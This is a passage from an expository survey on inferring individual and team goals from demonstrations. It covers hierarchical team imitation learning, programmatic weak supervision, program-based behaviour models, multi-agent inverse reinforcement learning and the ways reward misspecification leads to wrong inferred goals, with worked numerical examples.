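In Movers, 20% is about nine labelled recordings, which makes the result impressive. In Cleanup, however, almost a third of the steps were wrong even with complete labels. The setup also removed much of the vagueness that goals have in ordinary teamwork, because participants chose from a short list and could only pick up or drop something at the destination they had selected. Only one member of each team was human.

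BTIL's other weakness is that it stores what it learns in tables. Movers takes place on a grid of 7 by 7 squares but has 38,988 possible states. A full table of how one agent's goals change would have needed about 5 terabytes, so Seo and Unhelkar had to simplify it.

### Replacing the tables with networks

*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) presents their later algorithm, the Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL), which uses neural networks instead and infers each member's goals separately. DTIL also allows for members who see only their immediate surroundings. For example, a person at one conveyor belt may not know whether a colleague is already looking after the other belt, so both can end up at the same one.

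DTIL gives each member a policy with two levels:

$$\zeta_i(x \mid o, x^-) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_i(a \mid o, x)$$

The upper level, $\zeta_i$, chooses the next subtask $x$ from what member $i$ observes, $o$, and the previous subtask $x^-$. The lower level, $\pi_i$, chooses an action $a$ that suits the subtask. Training repeats three steps:

1. DTIL finds the most probable sequence of subtasks for each unlabelled recording, weighing slips against changes of goal much as in the example with Alice.
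2. It runs the current policies in a simulator.
3. It adjusts the lower level until combinations of observation, subtask and action occur about as often in the simulator as in the recordings. It adjusts the upper level in the same way, using combinations of observation, previous subtask and next subtask.

The simulator matters because small mistakes accumulate, and a policy trained only on recordings has no training in the situations its own mistakes lead to. The drawback is that DTIL needs a simulator of the task, whereas BTIL can learn from the recordings alone.

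Without any labels, DTIL can discover four modes in a member's behaviour but cannot match them to four named subtasks, because all 24 possible matchings fit the recordings equally well. A few labels determine which name belongs to which mode. They can also lead the algorithm to a better division into subtasks, which is useful because Seo and Unhelkar prove only that the training converges to a local optimum, and only under certain conditions.

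They trained DTIL on 50 demonstrations per task, with subtask labels for 20% of them, or ten demonstrations. The tasks that tested how well it recognised subtasks all had two agents:

| Task | Random guess | BTIL, correct subtask (each agent) | DTIL, correct subtask (each agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conveyor belts | 50% | not tested | 75%, 75% |
| Similar task with three jobs | 33% | not tested | 78%, 72% |
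| Movers | 25% | 90%, 91% | 78%, 78% |
| Flood | 25% | 53%, 62% | 61%, 57% |

BTIL, the older method, inferred goals better than DTIL in Movers and about as well in Flood, a rescue task. But when the learned policies had to carry out Movers, BTIL scored −150, while DTIL with labels scored −99, the same as the experts. Seo and Unhelkar attribute BTIL's poor score to accumulated mistakes. Recognising a goal in a recording of an expert only requires good estimates for the situations experts get into, whereas acting on the goal also requires good estimates for situations where something has gone wrong.

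A high task score is also weak evidence that an algorithm has inferred the agents' goals. An algorithm that did not represent subtasks scored −107 in Movers, almost as well as the experts. It had learned one way to do the task without learning what each agent was aiming for at a given moment.

DTIL's evidence on goals is weaker than BTIL's in one respect, because all of it comes from artificial agents that the researchers built with subtasks in mind. Two tasks in the battle game StarCraft used teams of five, but those agents had no subtasks, so DTIL's accuracy at inferring subtasks in teams of that size is unknown. The savings for five agents follow from arithmetic. DTIL also needs a complete list of subtasks in advance, which would be hard to write for many jobs.

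### Scripts that write the labels

Labelling a fifth of the recordings by hand is feasible for 50 demonstrations but not for a season of basketball. In *Generating Multi-Agent Trajectories using Programmatic Weak Supervision*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2018) had 107,146 training clips, each showing the five attacking players for about eight seconds, and wrote a short program to label them.

The program divides half the court into 90 boxes, each 5 feet square. At every moment, it labels a player's goal as the next box where that player will stand still. In outline, for one player:

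```
for each moment, from the last to the first:
    if the player's speed is below a threshold:
        goal = the box the player is in
    label this moment with goal
```

Such a program is called a labelling function, and labelling data this way is called programmatic weak supervision. "Weak" means that the labels take little work to produce but some are wrong. If a player stops because a defender is in the way, the program labels his goal as a place he never wanted to reach. If he runs to the corner to draw a defender away from a teammate, the program labels the corner as his goal but doesn't record why he ran there. Like the inspection robot's method, the program treats goals as places.

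Assigning one of 90 boxes to each of five players gives about 5.9 billion possible combinations, too many to list. Zhan and colleagues instead trained one neural network to predict the next labels for all five players from the play so far. Five other networks, one per player, then generate the movements. Each receives the whole team's labels, which is how the model represents coordination. When the researchers changed one player's path and goals, the predicted goals of another player shifted so that the two used different parts of the court.

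Fourteen professional sports analysts compared generated plays. They found the new model's plays more realistic than those of a single network without goal labels in all 25 comparisons. Against separate networks for each player, also without labels, the new model won 15 comparisons, tied four and lost six. It still had a player out of bounds in 15.5% of frames, compared with 33.8% for the separate networks and 2.2% in the real data.

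The choice of labelling program affected the results. With a cruder program, which labelled each player's goal as the box he was in at the end of the clip, the model had players out of bounds in 28.8% of frames. Zhan and colleagues also tried to learn the goals without any labels, but the trained model made almost no use of its goal variable, so changing a player's "goal" hardly changed the play.

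These results show that stopping places are useful for generating believable basketball, but they don't test whether the labels were the players' goals, and nobody asked the players what they had intended. Only a second, artificial dataset allowed that check. In it, eight simulated animals either grouped together or kept apart, and a program identified the type of behaviour from the average distance to the nearest neighbour. The labels matched the setting in the simulator, but telling these two behaviours apart was much easier than inferring what a basketball player intends.

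### Combining several unreliable scripts

A second script can catch some of the first one's mistakes. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to let several such scripts, called labelling functions, vote and to train a noise model to estimate each one's reliability. Suppose a player is heading for either the corner or the basket, with equal prior probability. A script that is right 80% of the time votes for the basket, and two scripts that are right 60% of the time vote for the corner. A majority vote would choose the corner. If the scripts make their mistakes independently, though, their accuracies give the basket a weight of $0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.128$ and the corner $0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.072$, so the basket has a probability of 0.64.

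We can work out how accurate each script is without knowing the true goals by measuring how often the scripts agree with one another. In this example, the good script agrees with each of the weaker ones 56% of the time, while the weaker two agree with each other 52% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, both goals are equally common and every script does better than chance, only accuracies of 80%, 60% and 60% produce these figures.

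If two scripts both look at where a player slows down, the same defender will cause both to err, and a noise model that assumes the scripts are independent will overestimate their accuracy because they agree. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) therefore combines its label functions with a model that also estimates how strongly they are correlated. Zhan and colleagues used only one script for basketball and left combining scripts to later work.

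*Automatic Synthesis of Diverse Weak Supervision Sources for Behavior Analysis* (2021) uses program synthesis to write the scripts for recordings of mice, flies and basketball players. Its search rewards programs that differ in structure, and the resulting sets needed less data than sets chosen only for each program's performance. *ScriptoriumWS* prompts language models to write scripts, and *EvoPool* (2026) evolves them without a human author. Both are general data-labelling tools. A script for a team has to follow several people over time, and checking whether it has identified their goals is much harder than checking whether it has classified a document correctly.

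### A program for each agent

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) present ROTE, an algorithm that needs no goal labels. It uses a language model to write programs that could have produced the behaviour itself, such as "walk along the wall until you reach a corner, then turn right". They argue that much everyday behaviour follows such routines, so someone watching a pedestrian wait at a crossing does not have to work out where the pedestrian is going.

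ROTE gives a fairly small language model a record of what an agent could observe and what it did, and the model writes 30 candidate programs in Python. Each program takes the current observation and returns one action, and it can store information between steps. If a program crashes, ROTE can have the model write a new one.

A program's starting weight is the probability the language model assigned to its text, which is the product of the probabilities of its words and symbols. This works roughly like a simplicity prior. If each extra symbol has a probability of 0.9, a program with 100 more symbols than another starts with a weight about 38,000 times smaller. The published settings set a minimum for these probabilities, which probably reduces the penalty for length.

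ROTE then multiplies each program's weight by a factor for every recorded action $a$:

$$\text{factor} = \begin{cases} 1-\epsilon & \text{if the program predicted } a \\[4pt] \dfrac{\epsilon}{|A|-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate, which allows for agents that do not follow their routine perfectly, and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. Jha and colleagues' grid world has six actions: moving in each of the four directions, staying put and interacting with a block. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a correct prediction multiplies the weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by $0.1/5 = 0.02$.

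Suppose an agent is moving right along the top wall, and there are two candidates. "Fetch the green block" starts with a weight of 0.8 and "patrol clockwise" with 0.2. At the first step, both predict "right", and the agent moves right. The weights become 0.72 and 0.18, which leaves the probabilities at 80% and 20%. The agent is now directly above the green block, so the first program predicts "down" and the second still predicts "right". The agent moves right:

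$$0.72 \times 0.02 = 0.0144 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.18 \times 0.9 = 0.162$$

After rescaling, "patrol clockwise" has a probability of about 92%. If the agent then did something that only the green-block program predicted, the probabilities would return to 80% and 20%. Unlike in PROLEX, the household-chores system, a single slip by the agent never eliminates a program.

ROTE predicts the next action by running the programs and taking a weighted sum of their predictions. It can also swap poorly performing programs for new ones, which Jha and colleagues found helpful mainly when there were few candidate programs.

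Each program describes one agent, so an observer could run ROTE separately for every member of a team. With 30 candidate programs per agent, a team of five would need 150 programs instead of 24.3 million combinations. A program can respond to other agents because the observation includes their positions. However, Jha and colleagues leave team coordination for future research, and their experiments with human players used a grid world with a single agent.

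### Predicting an action without knowing the goal

ROTE predicted actions more accurately than the other methods in its tests, including in new layouts, but Jha and colleagues state that their work "focuses solely on action prediction". They suggest that if beliefs are just dispositions to act, a program's internal states could count as beliefs, but add that this needs testing.

Two of the agents they built show why accurate predictions don't establish what an agent wants. One patrols the grid clockwise by following the wall. The other plans a route from corner to corner that avoids coloured blocks. If there are no blocks near the wall, the two can walk the same circuit, and a program written for one will then predict the other perfectly. Keeping the route clear of blocks would help the second agent but not the first, and a helper can't tell from the circuit alone which one it is watching.

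A program can also predict fairly well without representing a goal. One published example from the grid world has the agent interact with any block it is standing on and otherwise move in a random free direction. In another example, the language model summarised the path of a patrolling agent as "essentially random exploration". Other programs do read like goals, such as one for a household robot that brings toys to chairs. ROTE's weights do not distinguish the two kinds, since they depend only on how many actions a program predicted correctly and how probable its text was.

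Inverse planning also considers how long a detour takes, which is why the short detour in the cabinet walk favoured "cabinet, then door" by only about 8 to 1. With an error rate of 0.1, ROTE would count each step that only the cabinet program predicted as 45 to 1 evidence for that program, whether the step took a moment or half an hour. That may be enough to predict the next step, but not to work out whether the person cared about the cabinet.

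## What joint behaviour reveals about each agent's rewards

Programs like ROTE's can predict a team's next moves, but a robot that joins the team also needs to know what each teammate wants. It will do things nobody did in the recording, and the others' responses will depend on their goals. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning therefore tries to infer a separate reward function for each agent from a recording of all of them.

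The usual setting is a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state $s$, and all agents choose their actions at the same time. The state and the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ determine the probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ of each next state $s'$. They also determine agent $i$'s reward $R^i(s, \mathbf{a})$, which can therefore depend on what every agent does. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agents are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them can increase its expected total reward by changing its strategy alone.

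Most methods assume that the recorded behaviour is an equilibrium or close to one. An equilibrium narrows down the agents' rewards even less than a single agent's behaviour does, because it shows each agent's choices only for what the others actually did.

### Rewards that fit an equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the rewards that are consistent with an observed equilibrium. For an equilibrium in which every agent always takes the same action in a given state, the description comes to this:

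$$R^i(s,\mathbf{a}) = \begin{cases} V^i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\, V^i(s') & \text{if nobody deviates} \\[4pt] V^i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\, V^i(s') - A^i(s,\mathbf{a}) & \text{if only agent } i \text{ deviates} \\[4pt] \text{any value} & \text{if another agent deviates} \end{cases}$$

$V^i(s)$ is the total that agent $i$ expects from state $s$ onwards, and $A^i$ is what the agent loses by deviating, which can be zero but not negative. The observer can choose any $V^i$ and any such $A^i$ and get rewards that fit. (The formula printed in the paper fixes the rewards in the last case too. That contradicts the paper's own example, which leaves them free, as the definition of a Nash equilibrium requires.)

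The last case causes most of the difficulty, as a stag hunt shows. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which requires both of them, and catching a hare alone. The game lasts one round, so there are no future rewards. The table gives player 1's true payoffs and two other sets of rewards, which Freihaut and Ramponi use as examples. Player 2 has the same payoffs with the roles swapped.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | True payoff | Alternative A | Alternative B |
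|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hare | Stag | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Hare | Hare | 2 | −1 | −10 |

Suppose the observer only sees both players hunt the stag. This shows that player 1 does at least as well with Stag as with Hare when player 2 chooses Stag. All three columns satisfy that condition (4 is more than 3, 2 is more than 0, and 2 equals 2), so they fit the recording equally well. The observer has no evidence about the two rows in which player 2 chooses Hare.

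A robot that learned alternative A would choose Stag whatever its partner did, so it would earn 0 instead of 2 against a partner who chooses Hare. Watching the pair for longer would not correct this, since they would keep hunting the stag. Alternative B instead adds equilibria in which one player chooses Stag and the other Hare, although in the true game either player would want to switch.

The true game has a second equilibrium, in which both players choose Hare and earn 2 each. From a pair playing this equilibrium, the observer would learn that Hare is at least as good as Stag when the other player chooses Hare, but not that both players would be better off if they both chose Stag. With a single agent, all optimal policies earn the same total reward, so it matters less which one the observer sees.

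Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the true game. This would rule out alternative A, under which two hare hunters would both want to switch to Stag. But the observer would need to know all the equilibria, and even finding one is intractable in general. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) instead keeps the whole set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour. For the stag hunt, that set would at least show that the observer can't tell from the recording how to respond to a partner who chooses Hare.

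### What a little randomness adds

If the players sometimes choose the worse option, the recording contains more information. Entropy-regularised games build this in by giving each player a bonus for randomness. The result is the Boltzmann model again, except that each player now responds to the average behaviour of the other. Suppose player 2 chooses Stag with probability $q$. Player 1's probability $p$ of choosing Stag then satisfies

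$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\big[\,q\,x + (1-q)\,y\,\big]$$

where $x$ is the advantage of Stag over Hare against a partner who chooses Stag, and $y$ is its advantage against a partner who chooses Hare. The true payoffs give $x = 4 - 3 = 1$ and $y = 0 - 2 = -2$. When both players follow this rule, they are in a quantal response equilibrium.

With $\beta = 4$, the stag hunters have an equilibrium in which each chooses Stag 97.6% of the time and Hare about once in 42 rounds. Under alternative A, with the same $\beta$, each would choose Hare about once in 3,000 rounds. An observer who knows $\beta$ could therefore reject alternative A after a few hundred rounds.

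Freihaut and Ramponi also value these games because they "yield a unique equilibrium", which would tell the observer which equilibrium is being played, but the equilibrium is unique only if play is random enough. With these payoffs, the stag hunt still has three equilibria at $\beta = 4$, in which the hunters choose Stag 97.6%, about 76% and 0.03% of the time. When play is more random, with $\beta$ below about 3.1, the equilibrium in which they reliably choose Stag disappears, and the only one left has them mostly choosing Hare. At $\beta = 1$, for example, they choose Stag 20% of the time.

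Inferring rewards does not require a unique equilibrium, because the recording shows which equilibrium the players are in. Uniqueness matters more when someone uses the inferred rewards to predict how a new group will behave. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the equilibrium is unique for every finite $\beta$.

The equation also leaves the rewards quite ambiguous because it has two unknowns, $x$ and $y$. We could, for example, swap player 1's two payoffs against Hare, so that Stag earns 2 and Hare earns 0, and lower the payoff for a shared stag from 4 to 3.90. If both players have these rewards, they again choose Stag 97.6% of the time at $\beta = 4$. The recording would look the same even with unlimited data and a known $\beta$, but the robot would again choose Stag against a hare hunter.

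Freihaut and Ramponi recover both payoff differences in one example, where two players with the same payoffs have different, known levels of randomness. One player chooses Stag 78% of the time and the other 89%, so each faces a partner who chooses Stag at a different rate. This gives two equations in the same two unknowns. Solving them gives an advantage of about 3 for Stag against a stag hunter and about 1 for Hare against a hare hunter, which matches the payoffs used to create the example. (The paper prints the first difference with its sign reversed.) This works only because the observer knows that the players share payoffs.

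Zero-sum games help for a similar reason, since a single table of payoffs explains both players' behaviour. If each player has five actions, their behaviour gives only eight equations for 25 payoffs, so researchers usually describe the payoffs by a few known features and infer only the features' weights. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which the equations determine these weights, and otherwise returns a set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

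### If people are not random in this way

The observer rarely knows $\beta$. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out that behaviour depends only on the rewards multiplied by $\beta$. A careful player with little at stake can therefore look the same as a careless one with a lot at stake. In the stag hunt, an observer who does not know $\beta$ can no longer reject alternative A, because it reproduces the 97.6% exactly if $\beta$ is about 1.9 instead of 4.

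Virk and colleagues deal with this by fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance, which lets them estimate $\beta$ from the data. If they choose the wrong size, all the estimated rewards are off by the same factor, but their proportions remain right. In simulated games with 20 actions per player, the estimated proportions stayed accurate when the assumed size was between a tenth of and ten times the true size. The proportions are enough to tell which of two outcomes a player prefers, but not whether one player wants something more than another does, which a robot would need to know to divide its help between them.

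Being wrong about why people deviate causes larger errors. The method treats every choice of Hare as a response to the payoffs. Suppose the hunters have promised each other to go for the stag, and keep their promise 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 4$, the observer would mistake the effect of the promise for a larger payoff and infer an average advantage of 1.73 for Stag, when the true payoffs give almost exactly 1. If the hunters never broke the promise, the left side of the equation would be infinite and no finite reward would fit.

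Virk and colleagues note that the model often fits human behaviour better than a Nash equilibrium without randomness. But the inference requires more than a good overall fit, because it relies on the exact frequency of rare choices.

### How much data it takes

Freihaut and Ramponi also work out how much data is enough to estimate the set of fitting rewards. Without randomness in play, the required number of samples is of order

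$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, |S| \prod_i |A^i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\, \varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ the number of states and $|A^i|$ the number of actions of agent $i$. The error $\varepsilon$ is the most that any agent could gain by abandoning the strategy that the learner recovers for it. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many samples.

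The product in the numerator runs over all agents. With five actions each, two agents have $5^2 = 25$ joint actions and six agents have $5^6 = 15{,}625$, so going from two agents to six multiplies the bound by 625. Methods that infer each agent's goal separately avoid this growth, but they do not learn how one agent's reward depends on what the others do.

When play is random, the two-player bound is also divided by the fourth power of the probability of the rarest action. If that probability drops from 10% to 1%, the bound becomes 10,000 times larger. So the more reliably people choose the better action, the harder it is to measure what the alternatives are worth to them.

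The bound gives a number of samples that is enough for one simple method, and a better method might need fewer. To collect these samples, the learner must be able to try every joint action in every state, as it could in a simulator, so ordinary demonstrations don't provide them. More samples make the estimate of the set more accurate but don't make the set smaller. In a six-agent game without randomness, an equilibrium constrains only five of the 15,625 rewards that one agent could receive in a given state, because in all the other joint actions another agent has deviated.

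### Changing what the partner does

If an agent's behaviour with a fixed partner reveals too little about its rewards, the learner can take the partner's place. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds according to the Boltzmann model. They measure success by how much the leader loses by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one, so rewards that give the leader the same best strategy count as equally good.

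They prove that in some games, even by this more lenient standard, watching a follower respond to one fixed strategy cannot guarantee a small loss, whatever the strategy and however much data is collected. The leader can address this by varying its strategy.

If the leader in the stag hunt started choosing Stag only half the time, a follower with the true payoffs and $\beta = 4$ would choose Stag 12% of the time, while a follower with the swapped payoffs would choose it 99.7% of the time. The two followers had behaved identically until then, but an observer could now tell them apart within a few rounds.

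Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm chooses strategies that are likely to reveal the most about the follower's reward. The leader's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of interactions, so halving the loss takes four times as many interactions. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. They tested the algorithm on artificial games and on a simulated wildlife reserve, where rangers try to anticipate poachers. In this theory, the follower responds honestly to each strategy, but a real poacher who noticed the rangers experimenting might behave differently to mislead them.

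When nobody can intervene, a recording of the agents from before they reached equilibrium may still help. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses behaviour recorded while agents are still learning. Before two hunters settle on the stag, each has probably met a partner who chose Hare, and how they adjusted afterwards is evidence about payoffs that can't be seen in their equilibrium behaviour. For each candidate payoff rule, DIML calculates what every agent would have earned from each available action, then checks how well a model of agents learning from those earnings predicts their next moves.

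An and Du aim to recover a payoff rule that someone has imposed on everyone, such as a hidden road toll, rather than private preferences. They prove that behaviour can identify differences between payoffs if agents choose according to a Boltzmann-type rule. Their simulations include games with a hundred participants. The drawback is an extra assumption about how people learn. If someone adjusts more slowly than assumed, the method may underestimate the incentive.

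### Concern for others

So far each hunter has cared only about their own catch. Economists have found that people often raise the group's total payoff at their own expense, as Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, note. They model this by adding a share of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own:

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

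Here $r_i$ is what agent $i$ wants for itself, $n$ is the number of agents in the group and $\lambda_i$ is the agent's altruism. The agent is selfish if $\lambda_i = 0$. In a group of two, it values the other's reward as much as its own if $\lambda_i = 1$, and wants the other to do badly if $\lambda_i$ is negative.

Suppose a hunter has the true payoffs and an altruism of 0.5, and the partner has the same payoffs. When both choose Stag, the hunter gets 4 plus half of the partner's 4, or 6. When the hunter chooses Stag and the partner chooses Hare, the hunter gets 0 plus half of the partner's 3, or 1.5. In the order of the table, the four totals are 6, 1.5, 3 and 3. A selfish hunter with those payoffs would behave the same way whatever the partner did. Varying the partner's strategy, as Bergerault and colleagues propose, therefore cannot distinguish the two hunters.

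Observing the hunter with a partner who has different interests can show whether the hunter is altruistic or selfish. If the next partner is indifferent to the outcome and chooses at random, the altruistic hunter's payoffs return to 4, 0, 3 and 2, because this partner has nothing to gain. With $\beta = 4$, the altruistic hunter then chooses Stag 12% of the time. The selfish hunter's payoffs are still 6, 1.5, 3 and 3, so it chooses Stag 95% of the time.

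This comparison assumes that the observer knows what each partner wants, which also has to be inferred from behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing every agent in two groups can be enough to recover all the agents' altruism exactly and their own rewards up to a constant, provided that changing partners sufficiently alters the effects of each agent's actions. For three agents who work in pairs, this requires observing only the three possible pairs.

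The proof also assumes that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium with a known $\beta$, that they know one another's rewards, and that each is equally altruistic towards everyone. People are usually kinder to friends than to strangers, so under this model a change of partner would look like a change in what the person wants. The proof further assumes that teammates fare better in some states than in others. If an agent's actions could not affect its teammates, its altruism would not change its behaviour.

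In their experiments, Villin and Dimitrakakis use a Bayesian method that does not require a perfect equilibrium. It first estimates how each agent behaves, then favours rewards under which that behaviour is close to a Boltzmann response to the other agents. In random three-player games, the error in the inferred altruism was 0.024 when the recordings came from four groups and 0.352 when the same number of recordings came from one group. Random guessing would give an error of 1.

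Another of their methods does assume an equilibrium, and having several groups mattered much less for it. Its error was 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one. The simulated agents were playing an equilibrium of the assumed kind, so the assumption supplied much of the information that extra groups would otherwise have had to provide. The method was less reliable in four-player games, and its assumption might not hold for human players.

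They also tested whether the distinction matters in practice, using a simulated kitchen with three chefs who work in pairs. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. The researchers inferred the chefs' own rewards, replaced one chef with an AI partner and set its altruism to different levels. When the rewards were inferred from recordings of all three pairs, the partner helped the remaining chef almost as much as one that knew the true rewards. When an earlier method inferred them from a single pair, raising the partner's altruism did not make the chef better off and sometimes made things worse, because the partner had the wrong idea of what the chef wanted.

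### Evidence from real behaviour

All of this evidence about altruism comes from simulated agents. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed pairs of real mice in a task that resembles a stag hunt, in which the mice got a reward only if they both went to the same place. With training, one mouse in each pair became the leader and the other the follower. The method looks for rewards under which each mouse's actual movements score higher than alternatives it could have chosen, given how its partner usually behaves.

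The rewards inferred for leaders depended mainly on their position in the arena, while those inferred for followers were higher when they were close to their partner. The difference between leaders and followers at a short distance was statistically significant (P = 0.026), but the study had only five pairs. Zhang and colleagues limited the possible rewards to the two animals' positions and the distance between them, because too many explanations would otherwise have fitted the data. They claim only that the rewards are compatible with the behaviour. A follower might enjoy its partner's company, or it might stay close because that is the easiest way to reach the right place at the right time.

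Zhang and colleagues compared inferred rewards with the true ones in simulated games, where they knew the true rewards. With continuous movements, the correlation was 0.83 in a cooperative game, but only 0.34 for the agent that tried to obstruct the other in a competitive game.

Human data have a similar limitation. Villin and Dimitrakakis mention earlier work that applied multi-agent IRL to human driving. A recording of traffic does not show what the drivers wanted, so it can test only whether the inferred rewards predict their next manoeuvre. A laboratory game with cash payoffs would be a better test, because the experimenter would know what each player could earn, could pair the players differently between rounds, and could check whether the method recovered the payoffs from the players' choices alone.

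## How a demonstration leads to the wrong goal

An inferred goal can fit every recording of one person or a team and still be wrong. This error has five main causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour. It starts with a potential, which is any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state. The new reward is

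$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This change is called potential shaping.

Suppose the cabinet has a potential of 10, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent earns an extra 9 for stepping up to the cabinet and loses an extra 10 for stepping away. The loss comes one step later, so it counts for only $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the two cancel. Anyone who reads the new reward function will see a large bonus at the cabinet, but that bonus gives the agent no reason to go there.

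Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, this is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour in every environment. In any one environment, many other changes preserve it too. If the penalty for the detour is 2 larger than for the direct path, someone who values passing the cabinet at 1 will walk straight to the door, just like someone who doesn't care about it. In a room where the penalty is only 0.5 larger, the first person would take the detour and the second would not.

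Random outcomes can also hide differences between goals. Suppose a broken lift takes people to the second or third floor at random. People who want either floor will get in, so an observer can't tell which one they want. A robot that learned the wrong floor would still behave correctly until someone repaired the lift. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that this problem is general. With any of the standard models, even one that describes the demonstrator perfectly, a reward inferred from behaviour in one environment may have the wrong optimal policy when the effects of actions change.

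Watching the person in several environments can narrow down the goal. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who sees optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics can determine the reward up to a positive scaling factor and an added constant. Neither changes what the person prefers.

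Nobody can collect demonstrations under every set of dynamics, but a smaller set may be enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that the inferred reward will transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the reward remains partly ambiguous. Roughly, the same actions must have sufficiently different effects in different environments, so recordings from ten rooms with identical furniture would not qualify. The old result still stands, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, still describes IRL as ill-posed, but researchers now better understand which extra recordings help.

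### The assumed link between goal and behaviour is wrong

The cabinet calculation assumed a rationality parameter of $\beta = 1$. The table repeats the calculation with two other values. As before, the detour costs 2 more than the direct path, and "cabinet, then door" has a prior of 0.1.

| $\beta$ | Chance of a detour if the person only wants the door | Probability of "cabinet, then door" after one detour | After two detours |
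|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |

After seeing one walk, an observer who expects people to walk efficiently is almost certain that the cabinet matters, while one who expects them to wander still thinks it probably doesn't.

Skalse and Abate prove that, under the Boltzmann model, a reward inferred with the wrong $\beta$ still ranks all policies correctly. Their theorem assumes that the observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action and can rescale the rewards to make up for the wrong $\beta$, as with the stag hunters' payoffs. The cabinet calculation meets neither condition, because it uses only one walk and fixes the costs in advance, so an error in $\beta$ causes an error in the answer.

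A wrong $\beta$ is also the only error that the Boltzmann model tolerates by this standard. If the observer needs only the right optimal policy, the model tolerates mistakes of any kind, as long as the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. Someone who always walks the long way round out of habit doesn't meet even this condition. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no deviation from it.

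### How large the errors can get

Small mistakes in the observer's model can have large effects. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. If the observer's discount factor is wrong, however slightly, the distance can reach about 0.5, which means that the two rewards have almost nothing to do with each other. The same can happen if the observer is slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

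Potential shaping helps explain why a small error in the discount factor can lead to the wrong goal. Suppose the observer assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ and returns a reward in which the cabinet has a potential of 10,000. Stepping up to the cabinet earns 9,000, and stepping away on the next move brings a penalty of 10,000. The penalty is discounted to 9,000, so the two cancel. If the right discount factor is 0.899, the penalty is discounted to 8,990, which leaves a bonus of 10 for visiting the cabinet. A robot that planned with 0.899 would take the detour for no reason. A larger potential would produce the same bonus from a smaller error.

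Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. With $\beta = 1$, someone who prefers the direct path by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers the detour by 0.01 takes the direct path 49.75% of the time. An observer could easily confuse the two. The mistake is less serious than the theorem suggests, because a person who is nearly indifferent loses very little if the robot gets it wrong. The distance measure does not include the size of the stakes, so the mistake is scored as a complete reversal.

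Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct a demonstrator who differs only slightly from the assumed model but leads to a very wrong reward. To do so, they have to make the person's behaviour odd at exactly the actions that appear in the recording, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They then prove that in better-behaved cases

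$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $D$ is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model. The constant $c$ is larger when a change in the reward has a clearer effect on the probability of the observed actions. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound. In grid worlds and a lunar landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward, and the same was true for a bias estimated from real human demonstrations.

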